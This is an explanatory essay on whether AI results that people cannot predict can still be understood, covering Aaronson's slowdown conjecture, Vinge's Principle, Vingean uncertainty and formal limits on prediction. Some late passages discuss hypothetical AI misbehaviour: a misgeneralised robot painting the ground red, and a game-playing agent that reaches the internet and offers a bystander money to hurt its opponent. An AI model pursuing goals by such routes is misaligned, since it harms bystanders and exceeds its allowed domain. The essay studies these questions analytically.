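# Whether AI knowledge that humans cannot predict can still be understood by them

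## What do "unpredictable" and "comprehensible in principle" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly produce results that people did not foresee, from moves in board games to mathematical proofs. A person who could not have foreseen such a result may still be able to understand it after seeing it and hearing an explanation. For example, few people can factor 8051 at a glance, but anyone who can multiply can check that 83 × 97 = 8051.

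In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured that humans could understand even a vastly more capable system if it ran slowly enough. Critics reply that a person could trace every step and still not understand the system. Others accept the conjecture but doubt that it matters, because following the slowed-down system might take longer than a human lifetime.

### What people fail to predict

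In this debate, something is unpredictable to a person at a given time if they cannot foresee it then. The factors of 8051 are unpredictable to most people, but not to someone who notices that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares always equals the difference of the two numbers times their sum, so the factors are 90 − 7 = 83 and 90 + 7 = 97.

Predictability also depends on what the person is trying to predict. This may be a single action, such as a program's next move; a piece of knowledge, such as a fact or proof the program comes up with; or a final outcome, meaning the state of affairs when the program finishes. A person may be able to predict one of these but not another.

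Suppose someone factors 8051 by trial division, dividing by 2, then 3, then 5, and so on through the primes until one goes in evenly. Every step is predictable, since after 7 fails the next attempt must be 11. But the result, that 83 is a factor, comes only at the twenty-third division, and even a person who knows the procedure perfectly has to carry it out to learn this. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses as an epigraph a remark on this point by Alan Turing, the British founder of the theory of computing. Turing thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us wrongly assume that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences at once.

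A beginner who sits down to play chess against a grandmaster is in the reverse position, fairly sure of the outcome and unable to name the next move. (Vinge's Principle generalises this: one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, since whoever could would be as smart in that domain.)

People can also predict an outcome without having the knowledge behind it. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long on the researchers' map, and by June the researchers had established that no route could be shorter than 855,528. They then knew the length of the shortest trip to within a hundredth of one percent, but not whether Helsgaun's route was the shortest.

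Forecasters often fail to predict the particular pieces of knowledge that current AI will produce. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in 2022 that the field was a long way from an AI system that could fill in the details of the informal proofs in Fortnow's papers. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog Fortnow shares with Bill Gasarch, Fortnow admits to not having imagined that AI models would find the proofs themselves within five years, and to having "given up predicting what AI will prove next". In the same post, though, Fortnow predicts that AI will not solve one particular problem on its own.

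### Checking, following and grasping

"Understanding" has at least three levels. Checking a result means confirming that it is right. Following it means tracing each step that leads to it. Grasping it means being able to explain it, apply it, and say what would change if the facts were different.

A person can check the factors of 8051 by multiplying 83 by 97. They can follow the search that found those factors by working through all twenty-three divisions, but may well still have no idea why the factors are so close together. Someone who has seen that 8051 is 90² − 7² can explain why. They can also factor 8075 without a search, because it is 90² − 5², or 85 × 95, and can tell that the shortcut doesn't work for 8050, because 90² − 8050 is 50, which is not a square.

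In school arithmetic, checking an answer and understanding it usually happen within minutes of each other, but in research they can be years apart. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program can check every step of a mathematical argument. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that a mathematician ordinarily reads a paper line by line and ends up with a deep understanding of why the theorem is true. Lean checked this proof without anyone reading it that way. Asked in effect whether this amounted to understanding the proof, Kontorovich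 answered "Not yet." Alpöge, who had released a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, conceded something similar.

People can also understand an idea before they know whether it is correct. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the mathematician Peter Scholze turned to Lean for reassurance about one of his own results. Presumably nobody understood the idea better than Scholze, but he still wanted to know whether it was correct. Thomas Hales, who had proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres, wanted a computer check to convince everybody else.

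### What "in principle" allows

A piece of knowledge is comprehensible in principle if a human could understand it when given a good explanation, outside aids such as paper and computers, and as much time as needed. Each of these allowances can change whether something counts as comprehensible.

Time is the easiest to put numbers on. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, reading eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would finish in about 24 years, which is possible within one career. At a minute a line, it would take about 140 years. So whether one person could follow the proof in its present form depends on the reading speed we assume, and on whether "as much time as needed" can be longer than a lifetime.

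If "in principle" allows many lifetimes, that could mean one person who lives for centuries or a chain of people who hand the work on. A chain seems good enough for checking a proof, because each person can verify part of it. Large Lean projects have relied on teams of volunteers. It is much less clear that a chain is enough for grasping the proof, because a hundred people who each grasp a hundredth of it may not include anyone who can explain the whole.

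If the human may use a computer as an aid, they can already check the Riemann proof by running a program. But the more of the work the computer does, the less of the proof the human comprehends. Most people would not say that someone who reads "no errors found" off a screen has followed 17 million lines.

A willing teacher can replace a long calculation with a short one, which extra time cannot do. The two squares, for example, reduce twenty-three divisions to one line. But nobody can count on this, because a long calculation may have no such shortcut.

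### Turing machines, running time and P versus NP

Theorists need a standard model of a computer to measure how much time a task takes, and Turing supplied one in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a strip of paper ruled into squares, as long as the work requires; a head that reads one square at a time; and a finite table of rules. Under a typical rule, a machine in state A that reads a 1 writes a 0, moves one square to the right and switches to state B. The machine applies one rule after another until it reaches a halting state. Turing modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and a person with enough paper can follow any such table by hand.

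Turing also showed that a single universal machine can imitate any other machine step by step, by reading a description of it from its own strip. Universality is the fact that every sufficiently general computer can simulate any other, though perhaps far more slowly. This fact inspired Aaronson's conjecture.

The size of the slowdown can matter a great deal. Complexity theory studies the resources that computations need, including how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Theorists call a running time polynomial if some fixed power of n bounds it, as here, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. A computer performing a billion steps a second would need some 40 trillion years to perform 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Aaronson treats polynomial as a workable stand-in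 for "efficient", but grants that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ on any problem of practical size, and that some growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential.

The 8051 example becomes more extreme with larger numbers. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on numbers 617 digits long, each the product of two secret primes. Checking a proposed pair of primes by hand would take roughly 95,000 one-digit multiplications, or about 130 hours at five seconds each, plus the time to add the results. Finding the pair with present technology and algorithms would take longer than the age of the universe, according to Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026), a Spanish-language report that cites MIT Technology Review. That estimate reflects only publicly known methods, and no one has proved that factoring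 must be slow. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without saying which.

The general version of this puzzle is the P versus NP problem. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. If P equals NP, every such search has an efficient algorithm. Aaronson compares this to a world in which anyone able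 to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that P and NP differ.

In a 1956 letter, the logician Kurt Gödel considered a machine that searches for a proof of at most n symbols. It could try all 2ⁿ strings of symbols, so in principle the search always ends, but for n = 1000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the search finished. Gödel asked whether a much faster method might exist, which is essentially the P versus NP question. If the answer is no, many problems that are solvable in principle will stay out of reach in practice (Quanta Magazine, 2023).

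The problem was still open as of 3 December 2026. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-made proof that VP differs from VNP, a related statement about formulas built from additions and multiplications. Theorists had regarded that statement as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

Arguments about human understanding that use P versus NP need two cautions. First, NP guarantees an easily checked certificate only for "yes" answers. Checking Helsgaun's route took moments and proved that a trip of 855,597 units exists, but the researchers needed another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, to prove that no shorter trip does. Second, the formal answer may not match what happens in practice. Fortnow points out on the blog Computational Complexity that P could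 equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while AI systems still handle well the cases people care about.

### The knowledge and the system that holds it

When a machine produces a result, a person might want to understand the machine's knowledge, the machine itself, or both. A person can understand one without understanding the other.

Factoring by computer is an example of a process that people can understand. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored a 270-digit number called RSA-896, using open-source software that Claude helped adapt to graphics processors. According to *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the run took ten days on up to 2,048 processors and did not notably speed up the underlying algorithm. People had written the software and could read it, but they could not have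 named the factors before the run ended.

Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, tend to present the opposite case. A network's behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings, called weights, which training adjusts automatically. Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that researchers have no real idea why neural networks are as powerful as they are. But a proof produced by a network is a mathematical text like any other, so mathematicians can check it, follow it and perhaps come to grasp it without any theory of the network. The proof does not help them much in predicting what the network will do with its next task.

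## Why can a system's actions be unpredictable when their result is not?

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, and they could not have predicted the computer's next move without running the program, but they could have predicted that it would play to win.

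### Vinge's Principle

Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its move in every position. Anyone who could do that could make the same moves against Kasparov and play as well as Deep Blue, and the programmers could not play that well.

Vinge's Principle extends this from chess to smarter agents in general. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, limits it to "domains complicated enough that perfect play is not possible". Anyone who approves the design of a more capable system must therefore do so without knowing exactly which actions it will take.

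The principle takes its name from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reprints Vinge's account of trying to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI safety, drew from this the rule that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors, because the author has to come up with everything the character thinks of. Authors can partly get around this limit. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. But since the author still has to solve the puzzle, this method depicts a faster mind much more successfully than a better one.

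### How far the argument reaches

The argument disproves only the claim that a person could name Deep Blue's exact move in every position, in advance and without help. Someone could name 39 of its 40 moves in a game without contradicting the argument, since the fortieth may be the one that wins. Many moves are easy to name. For example, anyone who knows the rules can name the next move when a player has only one legal way out of check.

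A very simple predictor can guess a far more intelligent agent's choices better than chance. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) recalls writing a program that asked people to press the G and H keys in any order they liked. It used crude pattern matching on the earlier keys to guess each next one, and was regularly right about 70% of the time.

The stronger player also needs something to find that the weaker one has missed. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that in tic-tac-toe, a human who knows the basic strategy can already play perfectly, so a perfect opponent can only draw. The opponent may still choose unpredictably between two equally good squares, but the game will be a draw either way.

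A better player must sometimes be unpredictable, but unpredictability doesn't make a player better. Nobody can predict the moves of a program that picks legal chess moves at random, yet it loses to almost everyone. Arbital describes a less extreme case, in which a system searches among options people rarely consider. It may often surprise them and still be less competent than they are. Many anecdotes about surprising AI behavior could be of this type.

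Finally, the argument does not apply to what a person can understand afterwards. An amateur who would never have found a queen sacrifice may see exactly why it works once someone plays out the three moves to checkmate. That understanding comes too late to help the amateur play like Deep Blue, so it does not contradict Vinge's Principle.

### Predicting by running a copy

A reader of Arbital's article objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its computations on paper. The article allows for this, since it limits the principle to prediction "without machine aid". A second computer could do the computations in a feasible amount of time, but the reader conceded that a person working on paper could not.

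In Aaronson's example of two agents, Alice and Bob, Alice can predict Bob with only a bit more computing power than he has. In complexity theory, a single program can simulate, in about n^2.0001 steps, any program that takes n² steps. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 1,000,700 steps instead of 1,000,000. If Bob is a digital computer, Alice can read its memory and disks without damaging it, monitor its inputs, and emulate it as far into the future as she likes. If the computer contains a random-number generator, she can still work out the probability of each thing it might do.

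A person with a copy of Deep Blue and a spare computer could have played Kasparov as well as Deep Blue did by using the program's moves. Vinge's Principle still holds, because the person would not have become a better chess player. At each turn they would learn the move but not the reason for it.

Even a copy of Deep Blue cannot show its tenth move until someone enters the opponent's earlier moves. Aaronson's formal definition of prediction reflects this by requiring a rule that turns future inputs into probabilities for future behaviour. A chess computer's inputs are a few dozen moves, but the inputs to a system that reads the internet include whatever other people write, so a copy can show only what the system would do if it read a given text.

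A predictor also has to finish before the system acts. A copy that starts at the same time on the same hardware finishes at the same time. The time hierarchy theorem rules out any general method of simulating n²-step programs in significantly fewer than n² steps, so the predictor needs a faster machine or a head start.

Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether anyone could copy a human brain in this way. A brain might depend on microscopic details that no instrument could record without disturbing them. Digital AI systems can be copied without this problem, so in this respect they may be easier to predict than the people who use them.

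### Predicting the outcome without the actions

People who have no copy of the system can often still predict the outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a distant city. He doesn't know whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he knows before getting in that the drive will end at the airport. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived on the other side of town and every turn were different.

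People usually predict by starting from the present and working forwards, as astronomers do with the planets. Sometimes a formula lets them skip the steps. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes. The same formula gives its position at any minute in between. A passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport can predict that they will get there, but not the turns along the way. This prediction requires only that the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight, can plan and drive well enough, and knows the city.

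The friend need not be cleverer than the passenger, who could predict most of the turns with a street map. In chess, a weak player cannot predict the moves because they lack skill, but Yudkowsky shows that the outcome can be just as predictable as it is on the drive. Suppose Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, whom Yudkowsky calls Mr. G. A weak player trying to guess either one's next move can only pick the move that looks best to a weak player, so in any given position the guess is the same for both. The weak player still confidently expects Kasparov to win, so that expectation must come from something other than guesses about moves.

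Vingean uncertainty is being unsure of a capable agent's next actions while confident of the outcome they will bring about. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates it with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In every position, an amateur writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. If the amateur thinks there is a 5% chance that Deep Blue will castle, there is a 5% chance that RandomBlue will. The amateur therefore gives the same probabilities for both players' next moves, but expects their games to turn out very differently.

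Suppose a game has ten critical positions, each with only one move that keeps the win, and the amateur gives that move a 30% chance every time. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the amateur's probabilities, finds all ten with probability 0.3¹⁰, about 6 in a million. The amateur still expects Deep Blue to find all ten. The 30% measures the amateur's doubt about which move is strongest, and the amateur has almost no doubt that Deep Blue will play the strongest move.

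RandomBlue gets stronger as the amateur does. If the amateur gives the right move a 50% probability each time, RandomBlue finds all ten right moves in about one game in a thousand. At 90% it finds them in about one game in three, and at 99% in about nine games in ten. At 100% it would match Deep Blue in all ten positions, and so could the amateur. Vinge's Principle rules this out for anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue.

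The same surprising move can lead the amateur to opposite conclusions, depending on which system plays it. Suppose the amateur assigns a 60% probability to recapturing a knight, 38% to defending a rook and 2% to a pawn move on the far side of the board. If Deep Blue plays the pawn move, it must have rated that move above the other two, so it has probably found something the amateur missed, and the amateur's prospects are worse than they seemed. If RandomBlue plays the pawn move, it has picked the move at random, so the amateur still thinks it is a bad move and expects to win sooner.

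In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the more a superior player's moves surprised him, the surer he became of losing. A reader replied that against an opponent who moves at random, each surprise makes a person surer of winning. So to learn anything from a surprise, a person needs some idea of how the opponent chooses its moves.

The two forecasts differ because, as Turing pointed out, a mind that knows a fact does not immediately know all its consequences. The rules of chess determine the strongest move in any position. A person with unlimited time to calculate could find that move, and would then have no uncertainty for RandomBlue to copy.

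Some of Yudkowsky's readers found this unremarkable. One pointed out that nobody can calculate the path of a pinball, but everyone knows it ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the cases differ, because a person who knows the chance of the ball bouncing left or right at each bumper can calculate that it will reach the bottom. A probability for each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to calculate that he will win, because a person also needs to know that he is trying to win.

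A third reader compared the airport drive to a thermostat. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, the room's temperature in a week's time is predictable, but the times when the heating will switch on are not, because they depend on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat turns the heating on or off as needed to maintain it. This comparison seems right, and it means that a predictable outcome with unpredictable steps is no sign of great intelligence. Deep Blue differs from the thermostat in that its steps are unpredictable even to someone who can see the whole board.

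### Missing facts and missing cleverness

Deep Blue's opponents knew every rule of chess, but in most of life people do not know all the rules, so a system may surprise them more deeply. A system is cognitively uncontainable for a person in a given field when the person cannot imagine or search through all its options. Deep Blue is uncontainable for nearly everyone, but only at chess.

A system is strongly uncontainable if it has strategies that an observer would not recognise as working, even when shown them, until told further facts. Arbital's example is a person from the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand running cool river water over the surfaces of a room, and might well have thought of it themselves. But if they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation, they would have no reason to think that it cools anything, because they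 do not know that a gas heats up when a pump compresses it and cools as it expands, or that electricity can drive the pump.

The 11th-century person may be as clever as anyone alive today, but extra thinking time would not help them much, because they could not work out the electric motor by reasoning about river water. They need a lesson, in which they could feel a pump grow warm and see a motor turn before going back to the sketch. A strategy can therefore be strongly uncontainable for someone and still comprehensible to them in principle, because a good explanation supplies the facts they lack.

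If a grandmaster shows a club player a strong chess move and the best replies to it, the club player needs no new facts about the world to see that the move works. This is one reason to be careful with chess as a model of advanced AI, because a system that works on chemistry or human psychology might rely on facts that nobody else has discovered. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* treats this as especially likely in human psychology. People then also can no longer say with confidence what the system could not achieve.

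### Formal limits on prediction

Vinge's Principle compares levels of intelligence, which nobody can measure exactly. The computer scientist Shane Legg obtained a precise result by comparing the lengths of programs instead, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

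For any predictor, Legg constructs a sequence that it always gets wrong, by running the predictor at each step and writing down the other digit. For example, a predictor might predict 0 at the start and afterwards predict that the last digit will repeat. The sequence then begins with 1. The predictor next predicts 1, so the second digit is 0, and the sequence continues as 101010 without end. The program that generates the sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to output the opposite digit, so it is barely longer than the predictor.

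Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, give or take a fixed constant, even with unlimited time and data. This limit is nearly exact, because Legg also describes a predictor that learns all these sequences and has a complexity only slightly above n.

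The theorem is about whole classes of sequences, so it does not imply that any particular complex system is unpredictable. One predictor fails on the sequence 101010..., but a child can continue it. A sequence of a million random digits followed by endless 0s has no short program, yet the rule "always guess 0" predicts every digit after the first million. However, Legg also proved that, for every n, there is a sequence of complexity about n that no much simpler predictor can learn. The proofs do not show whether AI systems resemble such sequences or the ones that settle into a pattern. Program length is also a poor measure of intelligence, since a long program may simply contain a long list.

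Another formal limit on prediction concerns time. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to learn its state after a million steps than to go through them all. A coin that someone turns over every minute is reducible, because its state depends only on whether the number of minutes is odd or even. An irreducible process might seem unpredictable to anyone without a faster computer.

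In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. Each cell's next value depends on its own value and its two neighbours'. Three cells can hold eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. To coarse-grain each automaton, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single value, and searched for another rule that correctly predicts how these values change. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. They do not know whether the other 16 failed because they lacked computing power or for a deeper reason.

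The cellular automaton Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks obey a much simpler rule, under which a block stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1, so any unbroken run of 1s shrinks by one block at each end every step. A run of ten 1s, which covers 30 cells, disappears after five steps of the simple rule, or fifteen steps of the original. Anyone can predict this without simulating the random-looking cells around the run.

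The finding is limited because nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. To the researchers' knowledge, rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules with such a proof. It can carry out any computation that a general computer can. They found a predictable coarse-grained description of rule 110, but it amounts to the fact that the pattern 01010 never appears after the start. So they showed that an irreducible process can have predictable features, but not how often people care about those features.

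### Does unpredictability rule out safe AI?

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He gives a proof by contradiction that a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, is unpredictable in this sense. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which is impossible by definition.

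This proof is the Deep Blue argument with a superintelligence in place of the chess computer. It likewise shows only that no unaided person can always predict the system's exact decisions. Yampolskiy grants that predictions better than random guessing remain possible. The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict the decisions must be as smart as the system, but a less intelligent person could predict them by running a copy of it.

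Yampolskiy then concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This conclusion requires a further premise, that a system is safe only if people can predict its every action. The airport passenger is also a counterexample to that premise, and so is a chess computer with a separate program that rejects illegal moves. Its operators cannot predict any of its moves, but they can be certain that it will never move a rook diagonally.

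The paper gives a better reason to worry, though it is not part of the proof. Yampolskiy notes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and claims that most of them are unsafe. The friend might get the passenger to the airport on time by driving through red lights. Someone who correctly predicted the arrival would not have known that, so people who care about what happens along the way need to predict more than the destination, though much less than every turn.

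Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. Others have used the closely related halting problem to argue that no general test could show whether an AI system is safe. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in an essay that, by the same reasoning, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator. Engineers can still build reliable calculators because they design programs they can verify, and don't have to judge every possible program.

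Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless suspect that even the outcome of running a highly intelligent system may be impossible to predict. They argue that if a simple method could predict whether a system will cause harm, the system could apply that method to itself and know the result of its deliberation without deliberating. They think no intelligent agent can do that with certainty, because the result depends on weighing the reasons.

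They don't prove that last premise but rely on its intuitive plausibility. Even if it is true, it concerns certainty, whereas the passenger is content to be nearly sure. The argument also assumes that the method is simpler than the system, so it does not apply to someone who runs a full copy of the system on a faster machine. Aaronson notes that agents can't deliberately defy a forecast they haven't seen. Alice can seal her prediction in an envelope and let Bob open it after he has acted.

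### When the outcome is unpredictable too

All of these outcome forecasts depend on knowing the system's goal. Suppose a chess program is equally likely to have been set up to win or to lose. A stronger version is more likely to achieve whichever goal it was given, but the chance that it wins remains about 50%, so its strength does not help anyone forecast the winner.

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. The developers of a trained neural network usually have to infer its goal from its behaviour, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth, which leads its developers to conclude that it has learned to seek out the square. When the robot is released into the world with red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to favour red surfaces,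 a goal that also fit every run in the labyrinth. This is a thought experiment, but the gap in the evidence is real, since even a perfect training record cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions in training.

A forecaster also has to know how capable the system is in the situation at hand, and general strength can be a poor guide. The online discussion *shortform 2* describes LeelaQueenOdds, a version of the chess program Leela that starts the game without its queen and still wins most of its games, even against strong human players. The same players easily beat another program, Stockfish, when it gives up its queen, although Stockfish reliably outperforms Leela in normal games. A forecaster who judged the two programs by their normal games would wrongly expect Stockfish to do better without its queen. When the opponents are closely matched, as Deep Blue and Kasparov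 were in 1997, even a forecaster who knows their strength accurately can't be sure who will win.

A system can also pursue its goal by acting outside the domain people expected. Arbital's tic-tac-toe player can only draw on the board. But if the computer running it could somehow use its circuits as a radio and get onto the internet, the player might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The scenario is deliberately absurd, but a forecast that assumes play stays on the board is reliable only if that assumption holds.

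People can predict some things about an agent without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine whose purpose is unknown. If it contained superconducting cables, people could infer that it moved electrical power efficiently and that a capable designer had built it for some purpose. Sufficiently capable agents with very different goals are likely to need energy and materials, so people may be surer of an agent's methods than of its aims.

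Yampolskiy quotes two people who rejected Vinge's claim that the world would be unknowable after superhuman AI arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an advanced civilisation would have great power to reshape the world to suit its values, so forecasting the outcome would mainly require working out whose values would prevail. This makes knowing the goal even more important, but provides no way to discover it. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule things out, which requires no knowledge of goals. Such exclusions are only as reliable as the physics behind them. For example, a careful scholar in the 11th century could reasonably have ruled out making ice at noon in July.

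## What did Aaronson argue, and what does universality show?

*The Singularity Is Far* (2008) was Aaronson's response to a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected technology to let people transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson accepted that superintelligent machines might exist one day, but he had trouble accepting that they would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs. A dog cannot predict what its owner will do at the office, and cannot understand it afterwards however it is explained. If people stood in that relation to AI systems, they could neither predict what the systems would do nor understand it afterwards.

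### A ladder that ends

The comparison with dogs relies on a ranking of minds in which snails, fish, mice, dogs and humans each stand above the one before, with no obvious reason for the ranking to stop at humans. Aaronson replied that a similar ranking of computing machines does stop.

Low on that ladder are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states and no paper to write on. An automaton with two states can check whether a row of 1s has an even length by switching state at every 1. But no finite automaton can check, for rows of every length, whether a run of a's is followed by equally many b's. Suppose an automaton has 100 states and is tested on every run from zero to 100 a's. That makes 101 runs, so at least two of them, say 40 a's and 70 a's, leave it in the same state. If 40 b's come next, it gives the same answer for both rows, though only the first has equal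 numbers of a's and b's. An automaton with more states fails in the same way on longer rows.

A Turing machine handles the task by going back and forth along its strip, crossing off one a for each b. So the step up from finite automata brings a new ability as well as more speed. Theorists have tried many additions to Turing machines, such as several strips, several heads, or a sheet of squares in place of the strip. Some of these machines are faster, but the plain machine can simulate all of them, so none can compute anything the plain machine can't. This limit on what machines can compute is the ceiling Aaronson had in mind.

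Aaronson then applied this point to minds. He argued that because people can follow a Turing machine's rules by hand, an AI could surpass them only in speed and memory. His example was a human who thought 10,000 times faster than we do. Such a person would be impressive, and a world full of them would be bewildering to live in, but the rest of us could still understand its history "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

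Aaronson also applied this conclusion to the Doomsday Argument, which estimates humanity's prospects by treating each of us as a typical member of some class of observers. The result depends on who belongs to the class. In the comments under the post, Aaronson wrote that beings a million times faster than us would still belong to ours. A reader, Michael Vassar, objected that a class of observers capable of universal computation would exclude many humans and include "brains the size of Jupiter".

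The step from machines to minds is an analogy. When another reader, Anna Salamon, asked how strong the analogy was, Aaronson answered "Not all that strong", though perhaps stronger than she had suggested. Salamon suspected that mice could also be trained to carry out a universal computation. Aaronson didn't know whether anyone could teach a rat to perform even the simplest logical operations reliably. He thought humans differ from other animals in that one can "feed in an arbitrary program" and have a human carry it out.

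### The slowdown factor

Aaronson (2012) gave a sharper version four years later, in the comments on *Enough with Bell's Theorem. New topic*. A reader asked about limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and Aaronson saw no barrier in the theory of computation. He thought an AI might keep upgrading its hardware, long after leaving humans "in the dust", until it reached the limits of physics, which he put at about 10¹²² quantum bits for the whole observable universe.

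But Aaronson did not think an AI could become as incomprehensibly far beyond humans as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. He conjectured that for every AI that can exist in the physical world, there is a constant k such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly well if it were slowed down by a factor of k. He added that the remaining issue was "merely" that k could be something like 10²⁰.

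At k = 10,000, the figure from 2008, a person who never sleeps needs nearly three hours to follow one second of the AI's thought, and about 27 years to follow one day of it. Someone who works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, needs 120 years to follow that day, which is longer than a career. At k = 10²⁰, following one second of thought without a break takes about 3 trillion years, or about 230 times the age of the universe. A person who did nothing else for fifty years would follow about 16 trillionths of a second.

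Figures of this kind are realistic. In his 2022 *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson described GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, as a network with about 175 billion weights. The network does roughly one multiplication per weight to produce each word. A person who took ten seconds over each multiplication would need about 55,000 years per word. If the computer takes a tenth of a second per word, k is nearly 2 × 10¹³ for a person who traces every step. GPT-3 is small by today's standards.

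At 10²⁰ steps, the "in principle" in the conjecture means only that the obstacle is the amount of time needed, not a kind of thought that is closed to us. If all 8 billion people worked day and night and could divide the work perfectly, they would need about 400 years to trace one second of the AI's thought, and each would have seen one part in 8 billion of it. Nobody will do this, so we can't use the conjecture to predict what people will manage at that scale.

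Even as a claim about quantity, Aaronson's argument is stronger than it may look. A reader called Jon pointed out that someone who could recognise a work of genius could also "produce" one by going through every possible combination of symbols. For a text of 600 characters, about the length of a sonnet, using 26 letters and a space, that means some 10⁸⁵⁹ candidates, and each additional character multiplies the number by 27. Aaronson answered that tracing an AI would be absurdly slow, but the slowdown would not be exponential, as it is in Jon's search. If the slowdown is a constant factor k, following twice as much thought takes only twice as long.

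Quantum computers complicate this. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, but the known methods generally take time that grows exponentially with the number of quantum bits. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible. For an AI that made full use of 300 quantum bits, the slowdown could approach 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. That is still a constant for that particular AI, so the conjecture survives, but 10²⁰ looks low. If an AI's memory filled the observable universe, there would also be no room for the notebook a human would need to follow it.

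The conjecture is also very hard to test. It allows a different k for each AI, so if people have studied a slowed-down system for ten years and still don't understand it, they may not have slowed it down enough. Inventing a counterexample doesn't work either. The mathematician Timothy Gowers noted in the same discussion that any scenario someone can present is imaginable, so it can't be an example of an intelligence we cannot begin to understand. He added that this doesn't rule out such an intelligence.

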